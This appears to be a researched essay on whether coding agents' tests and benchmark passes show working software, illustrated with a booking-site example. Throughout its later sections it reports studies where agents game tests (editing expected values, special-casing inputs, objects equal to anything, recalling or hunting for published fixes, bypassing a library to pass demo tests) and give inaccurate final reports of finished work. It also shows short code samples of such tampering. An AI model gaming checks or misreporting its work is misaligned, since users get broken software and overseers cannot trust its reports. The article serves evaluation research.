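OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers classed 249. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

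OpenAI's second audit also found tests that were too lenient, checking so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers gave this label to 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents gave it to 4.1%. Meanwhile, the best model's pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

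Experienced people wrote and screened these suites, but some incorrect patches still passed and some correct ones failed. Passing also doesn't show that a project's maintainers would accept a patch. In vibe coding, a test that wrongly fails can cause further harm, because the agent may change correct code to make it pass.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

The developers who wrote these benchmarks' tests at least knew what their fixes were meant to do. On the booking site, the agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same short request, so if it misread the request, both can contain the same mistake.

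Suppose the physiotherapist wrote that clients can cancel free of charge "until the day before", meaning up to midnight the night before. The agent takes it to mean at least 24 hours ahead and writes the fee function above. A client with an appointment at four on Tuesday afternoon cancels at six on Monday evening, 22 hours ahead. The physiotherapist would charge nothing, but the site charges 20 dollars, and the agent's tests pass because the agent based them on the same 24-hour rule.

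A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the probability that the code is wrong. If it is wrong, let *c* be the probability that the tests contain the same error, in which case they pass. If they do not share the error, let *d* be the probability that they catch it. The probability that wrong code gets through is then

*e* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the code is wrong 20% of the time (*e* = 0.2) and independent tests catch 90% of errors (*d* = 0.9). If the tests rarely share the code's errors (*c* = 0.1), 3.8% of all code is wrong but still passes. If they usually do (*c* = 0.8), the figure is 16.4%. More thorough tests hardly help in the second case, since raising *d* to 0.99 lowers the figure only to 16%.

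A pass is also weaker evidence that the code is correct when *c* is higher. Before the tests run, the chance that the code is wrong is 20%. If we assume for simplicity that correct code always passes, a pass lowers that chance to about 4.5% when *c* is 0.1, but only to 17% when *c* is 0.8, and the user sees the same passing result in both cases.

Nobody knows the value of *c* for a given agent and task, but there are old reasons to expect it to be well above zero. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer. This works well if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification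 for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest each passed more than 99% of the tests. This fits the rule of three, by which passing 200 random tests puts a program's failure rate below about 1.5%. But the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some tests, eight of the 27 failed at once. If each program had failed independently on 1% of tests, a higher rate than any of them had, eight would have failed together on about one test in five billion.

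Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions, even when they work alone. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Proponents of the voting method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of the critics of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done. Butler and Finelli at NASA also found the independence assumption problematic.

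A test's expected value is a second answer to a question the code has answered, much like the output of a second program. The students were different people who worked separately, but when an agent writes tests after the code, the same model produces both, with its own code in context.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it then writes. They had five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to short Python tasks, and kept only solutions that were wrong in ways that were fairly hard to notice. Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation where it had produced the faulty code and in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

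The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and those written from the description alone detected about 25%. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step before writing the tests, or to check them afterwards, did not make up for the effect of seeing the code. Coverage did not reveal the problem either, since the tests ran about 95% of the lines or more in both settings.

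By the formula, the tests catch a fraction (1 − *c*)*d* of the faults. This fraction could be low because the tests share the error or because they never try a revealing input, one where the faulty and correct versions give different outputs. Detection rates alone cannot separate these explanations, but Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test ran the code on a revealing input. Tests written from the description alone often did so less than the others, yet they caught more faults. When the model had its code in view, it evidently tended to find the revealing input and then write down the wrong answer as the expected one.

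The low rates can't be taken as typical, because the researchers picked faults that were hard to catch, and today's best models would probably catch more of them. The comparison between the two settings is more useful, and it held even when the researchers made the task descriptions vaguer, as a vibe coder's often are. Starting afresh still did not make the tests independent, because the same model interpreted the same description.

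### How good agents' tests are

By the usual measures, agents now write better tests than people do. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, took 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, removed the tests that people had written, and had three agents write new ones. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers renamed things in the code and deleted most of the documentation to make it harder for a model to recall the original tests, although Codex still recognised some of the projects. They then planted up to 120 faults in each project. These are the mean mutation scores:

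| Projects | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.724 | 0.625 |
| Small (up to 1,000 lines) | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.674 |
| Medium (1,000–5,000 lines) | 0.817 | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.616 |
| Large (5,000–10,000 lines) | 0.752 | 0.647 | 0.546 | 0.566 |

The human tests missed more than a third of the planted faults, so they are a modest standard. The agents' lead shrinks as projects grow, and on the large ones Codex falls slightly behind. Ten thousand lines is still small for commercial software, which also often has more mature tests than open-source projects, as Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge. Their results should reassure someone with a small project like the booking site more than a company with a big one.

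Part of the agents' lead comes from the number of tests they wrote. Claude Code wrote an average of 299 per project and Codex 47. When the researchers replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful, 13.5% of Claude Code's tests still passed, as did 8.1% of Codex's and 10.7% of the human tests. Those tests had not been checking the functions' behaviour. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fill particular gaps in a project's tests, found that stronger models write fewer, more precise tests that catch the right failures, so writing a lot of tests is not in general a sign of skill.

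A high mutation score does not rule out a misreading shared by the code and its tests. Every mutant is a small change to the code as written, so a suite that kills them all protects the code's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. With the extra check at exactly 24 hours, the fee function's tests kill all five mutants, but the site still overcharges the client who cancels on Monday evening. If a mutant happened to correct an error, the tests would fail, and the correction would be scored as a detected fault.

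Pasternak and colleagues found such a case in Codex's work on a geometry library, whose formula for the area of a circle gives 2πr² instead of πr². Codex noted the mistake in its reasoning, but then wrote a test that requires a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π instead of 4π. Its instructions, which forbade changing the library's code and required all tests to pass at the end, partly explain this choice. But anyone who later corrects the formula will make this test fail.

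In another project, Codex first wrote a test that expected a clear error message when required data is missing. The program instead failed later with an unrelated error, so Codex changed the test to expect that error. Of the 675 Codex runs the researchers examined, 11.1% kept at least one expected result that was similarly wrong or too weak. In 15.3%, Codex skipped relevant code or dropped something it had identified as worth testing, and in 55.7% it never tried to measure coverage. On 41 of the projects, a prompt that warned against these failures raised the mutation score from about 70% to 74%.

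Agents also stop before they have tested everything they could. Besides the single Gemini CLI run that ended at 31% branch coverage, Gu and colleagues report averages over 80 complex units of Java code. In one attempt each, Gemini CLI's tests covered 43.8% of the branches and Claude Code's covered 79.0%, both with small, cheap models. When the researchers had Gemini CLI go through the same task eight times in a row, its branch coverage rose to 70.2%, so it could have written many of the missing tests the first time.

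Both of these studies asked the agents for thorough tests. In everyday work, an agent is usually asked for a feature or a repair and decides for itself what tests to write, if any. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents in Java and Python projects. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also added or changed tests.

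The researchers then ran the projects' test suites on 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that maintainers had merged. The existing tests ran 61.5% of the agents' changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. For those pull requests, a passing suite is evidence only that the change did not break something else.

When the agents added their own tests, average coverage of the changed lines rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But most of these pull requests gained no coverage. In Java, this was often because the existing tests already covered all the changed lines. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain did include new tests, but these ran code other than the lines the agent had changed. Error-handling code was tested least. In both languages, the tests missed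 more than 80% of the changed lines inside blocks that catch errors, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. On the booking site, such lines might decide what happens when a payment fails halfway. Dipongkor and colleagues did not compare the agents with human developers, so the figures do not show that agents test their changes less than people do.

Agents' tests also make heavy use of *mocks*, stand-ins for real components that let a test run in isolation. A test of the booking site might replace the email service with a mock that always reports success, to avoid sending real emails to clients. This is normal practice, but the mock is based on the agent's assumptions about the email service. If the real service reports a rejected address differently than the agent assumed, the code and the mock can contain the same mistake, and the test still passes.

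Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, counted mocks in more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes) made to 2,168 repositories in 2025. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The non-agent group must include some people who used an agent that left no trace, so the true gap may be wider. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock" and "fake", and a manual check of 100 cases confirmed 94. They did not judge whether each mock was excessive, so the higher rate does not show whether agents mock too much.

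### Whether writing tests helps an agent solve the task

Even an imperfect test might help an agent by exposing some of its mistakes while it works. Chen, Peng and colleagues looked for this effect in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). Six models used the same simple harness and could choose whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8% of them, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking created test files on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

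Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also reran four of them with changed instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 problems both times, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. Gemini solved 366, down from 371, although many of its original runs had already included tests. Without new test files, Kimi solved 13 fewer problems and DeepSeek nine fewer, but Kimi's runs used about half as much input text. None of the four models had a statistically significant change in the number of problems solved.

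The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Kimi's result is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, and each model attempted each problem only once per set of instructions. The agents could also run the project's existing tests, which may have supplied most of the useful feedback. A booking site that an agent built from scratch has no such tests. The faults in SWE-bench Verified matter less here than in a ranking of models, because the same hidden tests graded both conditions.

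The contents of the test files may help explain why they made so little difference. All five models that wrote enough of these files to analyse used more statements that print a value than assertions, which fail if a value is wrong. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five assertions per problem. The agents were largely using the files to see what the program does, as a programmer might when looking for a bug. A file that only prints values passes as long as the program runs without crashing.

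## Agents that satisfy the tests without delivering what was asked

Suppose the physiotherapist discovers that her site charged the client who cancelled on Monday evening. She tells the agent that cancelling must be free until midnight the night before. The agent writes a test for that client's case, and the test fails because the code still follows the 24-hour rule:

```python
def cancellation_fee(cancelled, appointment):
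    if appointment - cancelled >= timedelta(hours=24):
        return 0
    return 20

def test_free_the_evening_before():
    monday_6pm = datetime(2026, 12, 7, 18)
    tuesday_4pm = datetime(2026, 12, 8, 16)
    assert cancellation_fee(monday_6pm, tuesday_4pm) == 0
```

The proper repair is to compare the two dates instead of counting hours. But the agent could also get a pass by editing the last line of the test so that it expects the wrong fee:

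```python
    assert cancellation_fee(monday_6pm, tuesday_4pm) == 20
```

Or it could leave the test alone and write a special case for the test's input:

```python
def cancellation_fee(cancelled, appointment):
    if cancelled == datetime(2026, 12, 7, 18):
        return 0
    if appointment - cancelled >= timedelta(hours=24):
        return 0
    return 20
```

If the agent edits the test, the site still overcharges, and the test will now fail if anyone corrects the fee. If the agent adds the special case instead, the test still checks for the right fee, but it passes only because the code has an exception for that one date and time. Other clients who cancel the evening before still pay 20 dollars. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, lists less obvious ways to tamper with the tests, such as marking a failing test to be skipped or changing a stored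 copy of the expected output.

An agent can also recover a known answer, for example by reproducing a published fix from memory. The code may be good, but the benchmark then no longer measures whether the agent can solve the problem. Finally, an agent can *build to the test* by passing every check with code that works while leaving the requested product unfinished, unused or absent. The tests and their result are sound, but the user doesn't get what she asked for.

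Researchers can't easily count how often agents tamper with tests, because changing a test is often right. If the physiotherapist raises her fee from 20 to 25 dollars, the agent has to change every test that checks for the old fee. Whether an edit is maintenance or tampering depends on what the user wanted, so researchers need tasks where the user's intent is unambiguous.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

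Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the task description. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which uses bug reports from real repositories. In the "one-off" version of a task, they changed one expected value, for example from the correct answer of 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. A program that follows the description fails both versions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. To check the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the developers' original fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and removed any task that either one passed.

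The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them. If they found a flawed test, they were supposed to stop and explain, not shape the code around it. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

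On the conflicting repository tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases and used two more inventive methods. One was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. The other was to record earlier calls so that a function could return 4 the first time and 5 the second.

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic runs its own set of impossible coding tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat, and two secondary sources give the results for three models from 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of the tasks without the instruction and 20.0% with it, while Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%. AllThings.How reports that Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus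 4.6 without the instruction, but on only 12.5% of the tasks with it. The newer models seem to differ from Opus 4.6 mainly in how well they follow the instruction.

The most recent results come from Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, who ran Anthropic's 5.5 models on ImpossibleBench's short problems in November:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | All impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
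| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

All these passes came from code fitted to the altered test. None of the models left an edited test in place, and none passed a conflicting task, which a single special case cannot satisfy. Sonnet is the mid-sized model of the three, so the tendency doesn't simply grow or shrink with capability.

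When Ghosh asked the agents for a final report, they named the special case in all 55 of the cheats he examined, including some from a variant of the experiment, so they evidently had the information a user would need. But they rarely volunteered it, and Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case in any of their 52 cheats when he didn't ask for a report.

GPT-5's 2.9% and Sonnet's 43% shouldn't be read as a trend, because the two studies used different harnesses and limits as well as different models. Ghosh also left out the repository tasks, on which models cheated most in 2025. There are some signs of improvement in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives the company's own assessment that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

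These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution. But tests that contradict the request do occur outside the laboratory. OpenAI's engineers found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct code, even though experienced developers had screened them.

### Recovering a published answer

The real fixes for Endor Labs' security tasks are public, as they are for SWE-bench Verified. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) audited how agents had solved these tasks. The instructions prohibited agents from looking in the project's history, searching the web or recovering an existing fix in any other way. The audit confirmed 182 violations, and in 137 of them the model had reproduced the published fix from its training data.

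To identify recall, the audit looked for details that an agent would be unlikely to produce without having seen the official fix. In one task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the agent's patch repeated the official fix's comments almost word for word and included the same lists of permitted and forbidden file types. In other tasks, agents reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, or cited the public catalogue number of a vulnerability that nobody had mentioned to them. The audit may have missed cases where a model recalled a fix but wrote it differently.

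Six of the violations were *workspace leakage*, in which the agent finds the answer in a file that the benchmark's makers left accessible. In a task from Mako, a tool for generating web pages, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the finished library in a folder used for testing. It printed the missing function, wrote that the installed copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", and then copied the function character for character. The session record contains no earlier draft or idea that the installed copy could have confirmed.

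Most of the remaining violations involved the project's history or the web and were concentrated in runs by two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Compagna takes this as a sign that stricter instructions work on newer models. When Compagna stopped counting these solutions, the share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 in Claude Code produced working patches fell from 80.7% to 73.7%.

Compagna acknowledges that using remembered fixes is not necessarily wrong in general software work, since human developers also rely on what they have seen before. If the physiotherapist's agent remembers how another project closed a path traversal flaw and does the same on her site, she benefits. Recall is a problem only when testing a model's ability, because it makes the model look better at solving new problems than it is. Nobody has published a fix for her booking site, so an agent that scores well by remembering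 fixes may do worse for her than its score suggests. The instructions also matter, because the agents in the Endor Labs tests had been told to rely on their own reasoning.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) treats recall as honest work and looks only at attempts to find the answer during the task. Gui gave nine models 20 hard problems from a private collection, drawn from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui had removed every later version of the code from the repository and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model looked for one at least once.

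In one run, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was asked to fix a bug in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that this was probably "a benchmark setup" and that the official fix might still be in the repository's stored data. It searched that data for abandoned changes, tried to reach the Linux project's website, and searched the disk for another copy of the source code. When these attempts failed, it returned to the user's request. On a developer's own computer, a search of the whole disk could reach other projects and saved passwords.

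The attempts clustered on the harder tasks, and no model made one when the task was to correct an email address in a comment. Claude Opus 4.8 made none, apart from inspecting the installed software once, which Gui considers ordinary for that problem.

Gui's count depends on a strict standard of honest work. As Gui describes them, the instructions did not prohibit looking for an existing fix, and a professional repairing an old copy of Linux might well first check whether someone had already repaired it. Searching a repository for deleted data is harder to defend as normal practice.

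### Building to the test

Test tampering, special-casing and searching for an answer all let the agent avoid the work that the test is supposed to check. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes agents that did all of that work but put it in the wrong place.

The Microsoft researchers chose a data table from the company's Fluent UI collection. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and navigate with the keyboard. The original is written for React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to recreate it for Angular, a rival framework. The instructions asked for a *library*, a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own pages, and specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" instead of "monolithic demos". The agents could read and run the original to see how the table should behave.

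Ma and colleagues graded the results with 222 hidden tests that operate the table in a web browser. A library has no web page of its own, so the tests needed a small demo application, which was supposed to get its table from the library.

The experiment used two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Each agent ran three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests and had to check their work themselves. In the second, they could run the tests as often as they liked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but the instructions called the tests "a development aid, not … the goal". In the third, the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance, and told the agents to finish when the tests passed and they had covered what the task required.

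These are the numbers of tests passed in each run. An asterisk marks runs in which the demo bypassed at least one main part of the library:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Tests available, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221\*, 222\*, 161 |
| Tests available, no warning | 222, 222\*, 222\* | 222\*, 221\*, 221\* |

Without the tests, both agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The small tests they wrote themselves did not operate the table as a user would. In one run, Claude considered trying the table in a browser but decided that its existing tests were enough.

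With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11 the demo bypassed the library. Ma and colleagues examined the code for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation in each run. Across the seven runs, they found 12 cases in which the library contained code for one of these features but the demo used its own copy, and eight in which the library had no working code for the feature. One GPT-5.5 run had a final score of 221 but produced no library, only a single 1,758-line file containing the demo. The agent's closing message still reported that it had implemented the table with sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed.

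A similar failure could happen on the booking site if the request were for a calendar that two of the physiotherapist's colleagues could add to their own websites, but the tests tried the calendar only on her site. The agent could pass every test by writing the calendar directly into her site, leaving her colleagues with a package that does nothing, or no package at all.

To confirm that the library code was unused, the researchers did an *ablation*, disabling part of the system to see what depended on it. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that does nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change in a Claude run whose demo did use its library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. They repeated the procedure for all 12 bypassed features, and disabling the library's code had no effect on any of them.

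In the run that scored only 161, the GPT-5.5 agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It opened the test tool's help page, built a genuine library, reviewed it and stopped, much like the agents in the first condition. Using the tests therefore seems to matter more than having them. Even the four Claude runs that used their libraries properly left out things the tests did not check. All three Claude runs without tests included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of their own tests, while none of the six Claude runs with tests included either.

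Those four runs also show that an agent could score 222 and deliver the library, so the tests did not force agents to bypass it. But the tests made bypassing it easy, because they checked the demo and could not detect where its behaviour came from. A project that routinely tested its library separately would have revealed the bypass. Ma and colleagues reply that a demo is the standard way to test such a library and that a competent engineer would know what the demo is for.

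The study covers one task, one harness and three runs per cell. Claude bypassed the library in none of the three runs with the warning and in two of the three without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues claim only that building to the test happens, and leave open how common it is. The ablation is strong evidence for that claim because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the agents' motives.

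### A compiler that had not been fitted to its benchmarks

An agent that develops software against a small set of tests can still produce software that works beyond them. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) looked for signs that Claude Code had gamed its tests when it wrote the Axon compiler under his supervision. A compiler translates programs into instructions that a processor can run, and parts of Axon have computer-checked proofs that the translation is correct. During development, the agent had checked its work on the Livermore benchmarks, a small standard set of programs, and it could have tailored the compiler to them.

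Rinard tested the compiler's components on randomly generated programs, which the agent could not have prepared for. In the first tests, 82% of 8,200 random programs exposed a defect in the part that produces the processor's instructions. Another test turned nearly 14 million programs into text and read them back in, and all of them failed.

A coding agent then repaired the defects, and the main evidence against gaming is how few repairs it needed. If the compiler had recognised the benchmark programs instead of translating programs in general, new random programs should have kept exposing new failures. Five repairs fixed the instructions, after which 4,600 new programs ran without a defect. Four small repairs fixed the reading and writing of text, after which 18 million new programs passed. Rinard also read the code around each repair and found no special cases for particular programs. He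 concludes that the agent had left isolated mistakes in an otherwise general design.

This is one compiler for a small language, and the person who directed its development is the one who judged its code to be clean. The same kind of agent also wrote the testing scripts. Still, the result is a useful contrast to the impossible tasks, which researchers designed so that agents could not pass honestly. Axon's agent could pass honestly and seems to have done so. Even without gaming, the benchmarks were a poor guide to whether the compiler worked, because its code passed them while still failing on most random programs.

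### Why agents do it

One explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, so it also strengthens any shortcut that passes them. Gui argues that models learned to search for existing fixes in training environments whose makers had left the answers in the repository. Gui gave all the models the same harness and instructions, so the contrast between Opus 4.8 and the others must come largely from the models themselves. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Ghosh's tasks also suggests that Anthropic made the two models differently in some way. Anthropic's published principles for its models permit unintended strategies in faulty training environments, so the company evidently expects some environments to be faulty. But none of these studies compared models trained with and without such faults, so the explanation remains an inference.

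Ambiguous requests are a second possible cause. If the tests are wrong, a user who asks an agent to follow the description and pass all the tests has asked for two incompatible things, and an agent that follows the tests has arguably obeyed. On Zhong and colleagues' short conflicting problems, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% with loosely worded instructions, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On the repository tasks, similar changes in wording lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Ambiguity can't explain the remaining cheating, or why agents edited tests they were clearly told to leave alone. Ma and colleagues' instructions about the library were also explicit.

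The third explanation is that the agent treats the tests as the definition of done. It fits building to the test best. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and delivered almost exactly that. The explanation also accounts for another ImpossibleBench result. When agents could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repository tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Many of the cheats had apparently happened because passing the tests was the only way to finish successfully. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less, so this doesn't hold for every model.

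Ghosh's records show that agents sometimes cheated on the short problems without first trying an honest solution. In 16 of the 55 cheats, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any tests. It had read the test file and, where the test and the description disagreed, followed the test.

These explanations are compatible, and training could well be why agents treat a task as done once the tests pass. The findings on wording are the most worrying for a vibe coder, because even the loosest instructions in ImpossibleBench prohibited the agent from changing the tests, while the physiotherapist's one-paragraph request doesn't mention tests.

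## Whether maintainers would accept the code, and how it holds up later

A patch can deliver the requested feature and pass its tests without exploiting flaws in them, yet still be a bad addition to a repository. It may duplicate existing code, break the project's conventions or make later changes harder. Maintainers of open-source projects look for such problems before they merge a patch, because they will have to maintain the code. Asking whether they would merge an agent's work is therefore a more demanding check than running the tests.

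### METR's experiment with four maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an experiment on whether maintainers would accept code written by agents. Four active maintainers reviewed patches for their own projects, which are all part of SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. Agents running five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written 296 of the patches. People had written another 47, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know who had written which patch, though some may have guessed from the style or remembered the human version.

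For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to merge it or request changes, as with a real pull request, and gave the main reason for any rejection. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that breaks the project's rules. A more serious reason was that the patch broke other code. On the booking site, an agent might change how a shared function handles dates, so that cancellations work but reminder emails go out a day late. The most serious reason was a failure of core functionality, where the patch had bugs or did not fix the reported problem even though it passed the tests.

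The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, all of which their own projects had already merged. On average they rated those patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste. METR treats the 68% as a measure of how strict and noisy the reviewing was, and divides every acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34% of the problems, the adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

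On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted score was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%. So the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with nearly 70% of the human ones. METR's headline finding is that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' test-passing patches, even after allowing for noise.

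These figures assume that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. That could understate the agents' performance, since correct code fails some of SWE-bench Verified's tests. To check this, the researchers had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems. Only one problem had a good patch among them, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

Style explains only part of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many of the rejected patches had functional errors. The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4's patches fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality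 than Anthropic's models.

The researchers also expressed the gap in terms of how long the problems would take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on problems that would take about 50 minutes, but an even chance of satisfying a maintainer only on problems that would take about eight. Both numbers are rough because the problems in SWE-bench Verified do not vary enough in how long they take to allow a precise estimate.

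METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its code after feedback, as human contributors usually can, and better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. They also did not hold missing tests against the agents, which favored the agents. The gap ranged from 18.3 points on scikit-learn to 43.1 on pytest, but each project had only one or two reviewers, so there is no way to tell whether this variation reflects the projects' standards or the strictness of individual reviewers.

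The evidence on whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing is weak. Test scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. When the researchers kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it was reversed. The newest model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since replaced.

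### FrontierCode and the models of 2026

For newer models, the closest thing to METR's experiment is FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. Its maker, Cognition, has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and uses FrontierCode to advertise the coding models it trains, as in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's testing and style guidelines. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

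Every task has its own list of criteria. Hidden tests check that the patch works and that nothing else has broken. Another check limits which files the patch may touch and how long it may be. A language model grades readability and design against instructions written for the task. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the repair has not detected the problem. A second model can adapt the hidden tests to the agent's patch so that correct code isn't rejected for using different names.

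Maintainers mark some criteria as *blockers*, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. Failing any blocker makes the task's score zero. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of all criteria that the patch meets. If an agent clears the blockers on five out of ten tasks and meets criteria worth 80% on each of those five, its pass rate is 50% but its score is 40%. A FrontierCode score is therefore usually somewhat lower than the share of patches that a maintainer would merge by the benchmark's rules.

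One FrontierCode task shows a flaw that the hidden tests alone would miss. The agent has to add a function that prints warnings and use it wherever the program prints one. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. This counts as a blocker in the task. Some developers would accept it, and much of FrontierCode depends on such judgements.

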